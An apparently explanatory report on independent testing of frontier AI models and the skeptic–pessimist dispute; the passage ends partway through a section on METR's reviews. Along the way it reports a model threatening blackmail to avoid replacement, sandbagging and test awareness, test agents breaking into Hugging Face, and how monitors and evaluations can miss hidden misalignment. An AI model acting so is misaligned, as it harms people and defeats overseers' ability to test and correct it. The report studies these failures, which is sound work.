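# Independent testing of AI systems and whether it could persuade both sides of the AI risk dispute

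## The dispute over AI risk and the people who test AI systems

Independent testing of an AI system is testing by people outside the company that built it. Testers may measure what the model can do, look for misbehavior, or check how well the company guards against harm. They focus on frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. The practice is young. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, traces its use of outside testers to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Interest has grown since then because people disagree sharply about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and because much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell AI.

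### Two camps, and the people in neither

In this report, skeptics think that catastrophic risk from AI is small or overstated, and pessimists think that it is substantial. The catastrophes in question are mostly very large attacks that people carry out using AI, and humans losing control of AI systems that act on their own.

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, speaks for the skeptical side in American politics. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants a "DMV for AI". The DMV is the state office that licenses American drivers. Amodei had just posted a long defense of Anthropic's views on regulation and AI's risks. Sacks's remark is an imperfect example of skepticism about those risks because it concerns regulation and includes no estimate of the danger, and someone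 could make the same complaint while still thinking the danger is real.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state the pessimists' view more directly in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years. They wrote that training a powerful misaligned model (one whose goals differ from what its makers intended) and using it inside the company "could itself lead to loss of control with potentially catastrophic consequences". On this view, the danger can arise before a company releases anything to the public.

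Many people fit neither camp. Amodei runs a company that builds the technology and also warns about it, and Lawfare quotes him as wanting a search for evidence of danger honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that begins with the hope of a dramatically better future, adds that nothing guarantees it, and then raises the possibility that companies are close to automating AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a pessimist about AI risk, took the letter as grounds for hope that "we will manage to not die" in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could also have agreed with the letter's opening.

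### From a task to a published claim

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The ones that matter to this dispute mostly measure abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Other evaluations test for bad conduct, such as lying, or assess a company's safety procedures.

OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024, shows how testers turn a worry into a claim. The worry was that a model might copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself and acquire money or computing power. Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI chose stand-in tasks. One was to load and run an open-source language model on a cloud-computing account that GPT-4o could access. Another was to write software that could be used for fraud. OpenAI also tried easier versions, with hints or with only part of the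 job. It then ran 100 trials with suitable tools. GPT-4o completed some of the intermediate steps but scored 0%. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o "was unable to robustly take autonomous actions".

Each link in that chain can fail separately. The tasks may not represent the real danger well. The true success rate could also be above zero despite the score. If the 100 trials had been independent and equally hard, 100 failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The trials were not equally hard, so this figure is only a rough guide. The claim also generalizes from a handful of tasks to all autonomous action.

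A reader also learns little from test scores without knowing how attempts were counted. GPT-4o scored 95% on OpenAI's coding interview for researchers, where a question counted as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded. It scored 19% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, with one attempt at each.

Some tasks have scores that are hard to dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, which the model passes only by finding a string of text hidden in a target computer system. But in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and judged the science too young for outside testing to certify a model as safe.

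**Elicitation** is the work testers do with prompts, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability, and it can greatly change a test's result. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When a project named Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

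They conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on ability but never an upper one. A model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, but when a model fails, the testers may not have found the right way to use it. This seems logically right, though a failure after months of effort by skilled people with full access is better evidence of inability than a failure after an afternoon. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score. AISI guards against this by keeping separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

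**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models are now so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The main fear is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. If a model failed a hacking test on purpose, its developer might install weaker protections than the model needs. The opposite problem can also occur, because a model that treats a scenario as an exercise may do things that it would not do in real use.

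Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, was less pessimistic when NPR asked him about current systems. He sees fairly strong evidence that they do not game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal. He also said that it is very hard to predict from a test what a model will do in other settings. The two statements are compatible, but a skeptic of AI risk could cite the first and a pessimist the second.

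### Who does the testing, and what they can see

Four kinds of organization test frontier models, and they work from very different evidence.

The **developer** has the most access. Its staff can examine the model's internal workings, training data, checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training), versions without safeguards, and records of how employees use it. They can also test for months before anyone outside knows the model exists.

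A **government institute**, such as AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can usually test a model before release if the developer agrees. The agreement determines how much of the model it can see. It can also draw on the state's knowledge of threats, which no company can easily match. Barnett and Thiergart point out that information about a hostile government's abilities is classified, so a tester without it has to guess how hard such an attacker would try.

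A **third-party evaluator** is an organization outside both developer and government that tests models or reviews a developer's safety case. By default, OpenAI gives these evaluators only models it intends to release. When a test requires more, OpenAI has supplied early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the model's written reasoning, which may help testers spot sandbagging. Testers first sign confidentiality agreements. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, received greater access in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A few evaluators now work inside a developer and have even more access.

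An academic group normally has the same access as a paying customer, using the released model through the public interface with its safeguards on. It does not see the training data or unreleased versions, and the company can withdraw the model during the study. Such outsiders can still repeat other people's tests. In 2023 METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, published a set of 12 computer tasks for AI agents (each a language model plus software that lets it run commands and use a browser). *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how an outside reader wrote a new agent and reproduced results from that work. This was a modest check, but the reader did not need a developer's permission to do it.

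### From GPT-4 to the pledges of 2026

Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether the model could replicate and gather resources on its own, and found that it could not do so effectively. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that a reliable judgment would require testing the final version and giving the model extra training, neither of which ARC had been able to do. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) gives this caveat some support. ARC's team compared an early version with the released one and found that the released model completed a few additional tasks, which the team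 thought might be due to OpenAI's further training.

Governments then set up their own testing bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute began to build its testing team in November 2023, and the United States created a counterpart. By February 2025, when Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, ten nations had joined a network of such bodies, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Testing remained voluntary for the companies.

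In June 2026 Amodei called for the law to require tests by qualified third parties in four areas, The Decoder reported: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. He wanted a government agency to have the power to block a dangerous model. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The pledges of the autumn followed that incident:

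- On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched a promise by Anthropic to give outside evaluators access like that of an employee.
- On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".
- On October 15 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access.
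- On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Several safety researchers told NPR that the November terms fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

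### What it would mean to persuade both camps

It helps to define success in advance, because more access and more testers do not by themselves settle an argument. A result persuades both camps if, in each camp, some people who did not already believe it come to accept it and change a stated estimate, policy or argument.

The phrase "who did not already believe it" is the important part, because pessimists will readily accept a finding that a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, and their agreement is little evidence that the test was good. The same is true of skeptics and reassuring findings. A single result can therefore move both camps only if neither expected it. Otherwise, persuading both takes a series of results from the same source, some alarming and some reassuring, with each camp accepting the ones it dislikes.

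The change also has to be in something people have stated, because they easily persuade themselves that they expected a result all along. The statement could be a published probability, a position on a bill, or an argument that someone used to make and has publicly dropped.

Accepting the tester, accepting the result and changing one's view of overall risk are three separate steps. Suppose a tester reports that a new model completed OpenAI's copying tasks in 60 out of 100 trials. One skeptic thinks the tester is under the developer's influence and stops reading. Another trusts the tester but suspects that the hints gave away the answers. A third accepts the result but expects cloud companies to shut such a copy down within hours, and so doesn't change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If the score were 0 out of 100, a pessimist may trust the tester and accept the result, but still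 worry just as much about next year's model.

Neither the third skeptic nor the pessimist is being unreasonable, because how far a result should change a person's view of overall risk depends on what that person already assumed. Someone who expected models to pass such tests soon learns little when one does. A person can also accept a result without trusting the tester, by repeating the test. And a person can meet the standard without changing their estimate of overall risk at all. For example, the third skeptic, who argued in print that models could not copy themselves, might drop that argument and rely on the cloud companies instead.

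## Why skeptics discount developers' alarming claims

Many skeptics discount an alarming finding about a model as soon as they see that a developer published it. They say that the warning advertises the product and invites rules that shut out rivals, that the developer picked the evidence, and that outsiders cannot check it. No test result can refute the first two charges, because they are about motive, but a developer can address the two about evidence.

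Some skeptics' doubts do not depend on any of these charges. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. Most of their argument would hold even if an honest company reported a startling test result.

### Warnings as advertising

Customers and investors can also take a frightening description of a model as a sign of how powerful it is. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the early example of OpenAI's safety report for GPT-4, which described the model getting a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The report left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, and the story spread as an example of machine cunning. The article suggests that a scary report may be "the best advertising money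 can't buy", since companies publish these reports voluntarily.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, thinks the companies follow a routine, which he calls "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because of the harm it might do, and released it later that year. Marcus points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, helped write that announcement.

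Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has accused Amodei of intellectual dishonesty, according to The Decoder. But his verdict on Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, reproduced in NewsX's *Mythos drama*, was "BS from self-delusion". These accusations differ because people who have deluded themselves believe their own warnings. A sincere developer could publish all its evidence and still be wrong, and then only a test by someone else would help.

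### Rules that shut out rivals

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to serve itself. Sacks was responding to Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature", and he blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. The reasoning behind the charge is that a large company can afford lawyers and safety staff that a company of ten people usually can't.

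Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei replied more specifically, saying that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, only once it exempted smaller labs, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

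The exemption is a good answer to the charge as it applies to startups, but it does not cover larger rivals or companies that give their models away. That part of the charge came up in July 2026, when Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Amodei wrote that his company had never called for a ban on open models and described the less capable ones as "a public good", but that he still wanted tighter controls on the ingredients of powerful models, such as advanced chips.

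Critics disagree about how the warnings affect regulation. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that talk of danger helps keep regulators away and leaves large companies in control, while Sacks thinks it brings regulators in. Both may be partly right, since a company could want some rules and resist others, but neither account shows whether the danger is real. Someone who sincerely feared a technology would also ask for rules, and some of those rules would happen to suit them.

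### The launch of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to sell to the public. The company said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Given a set of flaws in Firefox, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two.

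Anthropic's safety report, the *System Card* (2026), described "a striking leap" in the model's scores. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. It also withheld the technical details of many of the flaws. Verity News (2026) explained that this is normal practice while the software's makers prepare a fix.

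The first reactions varied. Thomas Friedman, a columnist at the New York Times, called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the announcement "a marketing post". In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus credited the company with "admirable restraint" and said that the model might wreak havoc, though it was probably not as bad as Anthropic said. He soon became more critical. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He complained that the testers had turned off a security feature called sandboxing, that free models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better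 than its predecessors.

Two weeks after the launch of Claude Mythos, Sam Altman gave the charge its best-known name, "fear-based marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who announces a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). His remark is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives because he was speaking as a competitor and OpenAI had just restricted a security model of its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber. However, Developments Today reported that the UK's AI Security Institute later found another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, performing at about the level of Mythos.

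*Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the financial argument to an audience that mostly takes AI risk seriously. It suggested that Anthropic might have published its claims without releasing the model because the model was not ready, and to build excitement before selling shares to the public. *The National Academies Launders Mythos*, by flyingpenguin, reports that Anthropic confidentially filed on June 1 for a share sale at a valuation near a trillion dollars, and widened access to about 150 organizations the next day. This timing fits the essay's explanation, but it would fit equally well if the claims were true, since a company with a remarkable product would also choose that year to sell shares.

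### Selected successes

Skeptics can accuse developers of selectivity without accusing them of lying. A commentary in DRJ, a trade publication on disaster recovery, accuses Anthropic of choosing real risks and framing them in ways that "consistently serve their commercial positioning". The Firefox test best illustrates this charge.

Anthropic built a test environment that imitated Firefox 147 without some of the browser's important defenses, and asked its models to turn known flaws into a working attack. One of them, Mythos, succeeded fully in 72% of attempts. Nearly all of those successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's makers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

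The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer took this further in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. He argued that nobody could reliably tell Mythos apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker Anthropic model, on the remaining flaws. Sonnet had picked out the same two flaws as promising but could not turn them into attacks. It did better once they were removed because it then explored the others.

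This objection is strong against the 72% as a headline but weaker against Anthropic, because the critics found the 4.4% in Anthropic's own safety report. The essay criticizes Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, for repeating the larger number alone in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*. Mythos also did something with the two flaws that Sonnet could not. The result supports a claim about turning a promising flaw into an attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would break into a fully defended browser.

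Security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie found a more serious gap. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they compared the announcement to "a highlight reel" and asked how often the model raised a false alarm. Anthropic had reported 89% agreement between its security contractors and the model's severity ratings, on a sample of 198. That figure covers reports that people had reviewed, not the model's raw output. Suppose the model found 2,000 real flaws. An amateur could use it if it raised 2,200 alarms, but if it raised 100,000, someone skilled would have to sort through them, and the danger from amateurs would be much smaller.

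Schneier and Lie also pointed out that language models do best on software like the code they trained on, such as popular browsers and open-source projects. Anthropic's examples came largely from such software, so they probably show the model near its best. Schneier and Lie were not much reassured, because an attacker who knew medical devices or industrial control systems could supply the expertise the model lacks.

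### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A friend of Marcus's who works in security summed up the complaint as "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself". In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, who writes about technology and attention, tried to judge the size of the advance from what Anthropic had published. He found one comparable result, a well-known security benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1% and its predecessor 66.6%, and called this solid incremental progress. Another reader could point out that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Neither interpretation establishes how dangerous the model is, and in April almost nobody outside the chosen organizations could run a better test.

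Some of the secrecy is justified because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help criminals. One commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* thought that Anthropic had made cryptographic commitments to its unpublished findings. Such a commitment is a short code computed from a document that lets readers confirm later that the document hasn't changed. The commenter argued that a company making false claims about flaws in every major system would soon get caught. This is a decent answer to the suspicion that Anthropic invented the flaws, but it doesn't help with false alarms, because a company could commit to its successes and never mention its failures.

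The problem continued after release. In June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with safeguards for general use. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because they couldn't readily tell whether the full model or a lesser one was answering. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to the lesser model was 100%.

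### How well the replies work

Defenders of the developers say that warnings can cost sales. Another commenter on the forum essay thought that calling a product extremely dangerous was a strange way to sell it to businesses. Events in June gave this argument some support. The US government blocked foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported, and Anthropic withdrew its latest models. The company's warnings may have contributed to the block, though the timing alone can't establish that.

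This reply works better for some warnings than for others. If a company says that its model lies to users, most customers will like the model less. If it says that the model finds flaws in every operating system, a bank's head of security may want to buy it, because the warning is also a sales pitch. The Mythos announcement was mostly of the second kind. Amodei has also weakened the reply. In a passage that Simon Willison (2026) quoted in August, he denied that leaders' warnings were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI, and blamed a longstanding distrust of companies and governments. If he is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic less than its defenders suppose.

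They also say withholding a model gives up revenue. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, and thought releasing Mythos would push it into the hundreds of billions. The forum essay called that estimate pure marketing, and a commenter replied that it only extended the existing trend.

The sacrifice looks smaller in hindsight, because Anthropic was selling a safeguarded model of the same class two months later. If Mythos would have doubled the company's sales of $30 billion a year overnight, a two-month delay would have cost about $5 billion in revenue. A one percent rise in a valuation near a trillion dollars would be worth twice that to shareholders. So the lost revenue does not rule out marketing as a motive, although it does make the crudest version of the charge less likely. The heavy safeguards on Fable 5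 are better evidence of sincerity, since they made the product worse for paying customers, but they also made it harder to test.

The reply I would weigh most heavily concerns unflattering disclosures.

 

The day after the launch, Anthropic corrected its safety report. It removed a quotation from an older model that it had wrongly credited to Mythos, and it fixed its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. These corrections did Anthropic little harm, and Eleos could have complained publicly if its findings had not been corrected. The commenter who found the marketing theory strange had a better example of Anthropic publishing unflattering information. The company had admitted to accidentally training against a model's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. This mistake can teach a model to hide its intentions, and outsiders would have struggled to discover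 it. A company that reports such things is not publishing only flattering material, but it can still leave out the false-alarm rate, and admitting other errors does not make up for that omission.

### What skeptics say would convince them

Newport would "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until outsiders can verify it. Schneier and Lie want independent audits coordinated across countries, paid access for academic and civil-society researchers, and compulsory publication of aggregate performance figures, which would include failures as well as successes. Schneier on Security does not specify what false-alarm rate would persuade them, so a developer could meet these requests and still face an argument about whether its rate was low enough.

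Ottenheimer objects that Anthropic's safety report included no count of the flaws, breakdown by severity, false-positive rate or steps for reproducing the results. He argues that "a result validated only against the system that produced it is not independent confirmation". On April 10, cablepull's *Open Letter* (2026) likewise asked the companies to submit their claims to real external scrutiny.

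Marcus wants government oversight of what companies may release because, he argues, the public cannot tell justified alarm from advertising. *Against Credulous AI Hype* asks for benchmarks that researchers have validated by checking whether a high score predicts the ability in question. One commenter still could not tell what research would change the writer's mind.

K.S., a reader of Schneier's blog, proposed a check that needs no access to the model. If Mythos had really found thousands of serious flaws, the makers of the affected software should be repairing them, and the repairs should appear in the public catalog of security flaws. Ten days after the launch, K.S. saw no surge in repairs there and called the rest of the announcement marketing.

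## Why pessimists discount developers' reassuring findings

A reassuring finding is usually that a model could not finish a task or scored below some threshold. Pessimists ask whether the model lacks the ability or the developer tested it badly. They also have a reason to suspect the developer's answer, since a company that finds its own model dangerous has to pay for heavier safeguards or delay a launch. But most of their published criticism concerns steps in the developer's reasoning that anyone can examine, whatever the developer's motives.

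### From a test score to "below the threshold"

A developer first defines a threshold in words. OpenAI's threshold for biology is whether a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The developer then chooses tests to stand in for the threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's copying tasks. For biology, these can include questions about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. After elicitation, the developer's staff compare the model's score with human experts' scores, the previous model's score, or a number they set beforehand. If the comparison satisfies them, they declare the model below the threshold and release it with lighter safeguards than a model above it would need.

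A reassuring finding has to hold until the next round of tests, while people use the model and the company trains its successor. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers therefore assume that milder "precursor" abilities will show up first and leave time to react. They see little support for this assumption. The dangerous ability may appear after the precursor but before the next scheduled test, and a single improvement, such as a better way of prompting, could bring both at once.

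Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025 and concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. The scores were often high, and the companies rarely explained why high scores meant that a model was safe.

His best example is OpenAI's biology testing of its o3 model from that year. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing the threshold for helping novices, and gave results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, meaning that better models could soon score no higher on it. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI still treated o3 as below the threshold and did not say why.

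OpenAI may have had a good explanation. Expert-level answers do not prove that a model would help a novice succeed, because a novice with an excellent adviser can still ruin an experiment. But if that was OpenAI's reasoning, no score on those four tests could have shown danger, and the conclusion rested on something OpenAI had left out.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. It said the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people past the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

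He asked the companies to explain how they interpret their results and what result would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy". He was unsure how much any of it mattered, because he did not expect test results to much influence the companies' decisions about safeguards or release.

### How hard the developer tried

Stein-Perlman's other main complaint was weak elicitation, and his clearest numbers come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had already scored 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the gain Anthropic measured between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman allowed that there might be a good reason for this, but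 he wanted to know what it was.

How a developer counts attempts can matter as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, where the model had one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Several attempts are closer to real use, since a researcher can run a model ten times and keep the best answer.

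None of this shows that the models were dangerous. GPT-4 Turbo did much better on Meta's hacking tests with better software, but Stein-Perlman did not think that the model had dangerous hacking abilities even then. He objected to Meta's use of the low score to rule out such abilities.

Developers can reply that their tests only need to bring out more than an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this. For misuse, only the abilities that people can bring out matter, and a developer has advantages over most attackers, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to train a model for the dangerous skill. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the company releases it openly, and a hostile state might try harder than the developer did. The reply also fails for a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester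 had brought out. A pessimist who mainly fears terrorists using chatbots should therefore be more reassured by a well-run test that finds no dangerous abilities than one who mainly fears losing control of AI.

### Thresholds in words and in numbers

Developers can easily reinterpret a threshold stated in words. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said the LAB-Bench biology test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, according to Stein-Perlman, it said only that its models scored below the threshold on this test and did not mention the earlier judgment.

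The policy behind the thresholds can change too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the risks that worry the company and what it plans to do about them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that the company can rewrite the policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust". Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers from its models, included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The same report rated the risk from automated research as low.

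A developer may legitimately need to revise a threshold. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, as the security blog rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so the company could hardly keep relying on them. But a developer that revises a threshold in the same document where it reports being below it will not persuade many pessimists unless it also reports the result against the old threshold.

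In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, and its system card addresses some of Stein-Perlman's complaints. Anthropic had asked people to work on hard biology problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the results people got with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said that they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Estimates of what people could have done without the model are weaker evidence than a measured comparison, but they are much more informative than a multiple-choice score alone.

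The card still gave no figure that would have counted as dangerous in biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the threshold, but complained that he could not tell what higher number would have. He raised the same question about hacking, where Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can run operations "completely and autonomously" and one of its tests, ExploitBench, was essentially saturated.

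For automated research, however, Anthropic did have a number. The company said it believed that using the model had not doubled its overall pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz pointed to an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their calculation 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. On those figures, the pace had probably not doubled, but there was a substantial chance that it had. Anthropic's statement is defensible if critics have to show that the pace doubled, but not if the company has to show that it didn't. Pessimists think the burden is on the company.

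The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, to say that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies when it either observes or expects such a speed-up, and it expected one from future models. This does not contradict the system card, which concerned the current model. Mowshowitz thought that the current model had crossed the line too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, gave his view some support by finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders could see how close the call was from a stated number, which they could not do from "on the cusp", but the number did not settle the dispute.

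### Models that recognize a test

Developers also run alignment assessments, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend when it has a chance to do otherwise. Pessimists trust these even less than tests of what a model can do.

Anthropic's August report makes an unusually explicit argument of this kind. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on hidden misalignment being very unlikely.

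Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. It says each line alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. That is legitimate if the lines are independent. But if models tend to recognize tests and behave well in them, the assessment of the current model and the clean record of earlier ones could both be wrong for the same reason.

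The reasoning about hidden abilities is also circular. A test of ability means little if the model is sandbagging, and the developer's evidence that it isn't comes partly from the alignment assessment, which is another test. Extra training can help break the circle where people know what good performance looks like, because they can train the model toward it and see what it achieves. Barnett and Thiergart note that this does not work for skills beyond human ability, since nobody can supply examples. They also think tempting a model to misbehave can reveal misalignment but can never provide robust evidence of its absence.

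Anthropic concedes much of this. Its report lists among its limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common, but it says its conclusion does not depend on any one argument. When Mythos 5.2 weakened some of the supporting claims a few months later, Anthropic held that its conclusions had been overdetermined, meaning that the remaining evidence was enough. Mowshowitz mostly agreed for the time being, but he worried about Anthropic's method of recording only what has changed since the last assessment, because a company could dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer held.

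Pessimists who make these objections should apply them to alarming findings too. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its makers, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the best-known example, in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being replaced. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said his team had closed off the model's other options one by one. David Sacks took the institute's criticism as proof that such tests exist to grab headlines.

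As with tests of ability, one blackmail attempt proves more than a hundred polite answers. But neither shows how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use. The institute's researchers want to measure that, and have begun writing down their hypotheses before running the tests.

### What METR found in Anthropic's arguments

Anthropic has let METR review several of its reassuring arguments, with more access than the public has. These reviews began with a trial run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage from the company's deployed models. They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted drafts and agreed with the finding.

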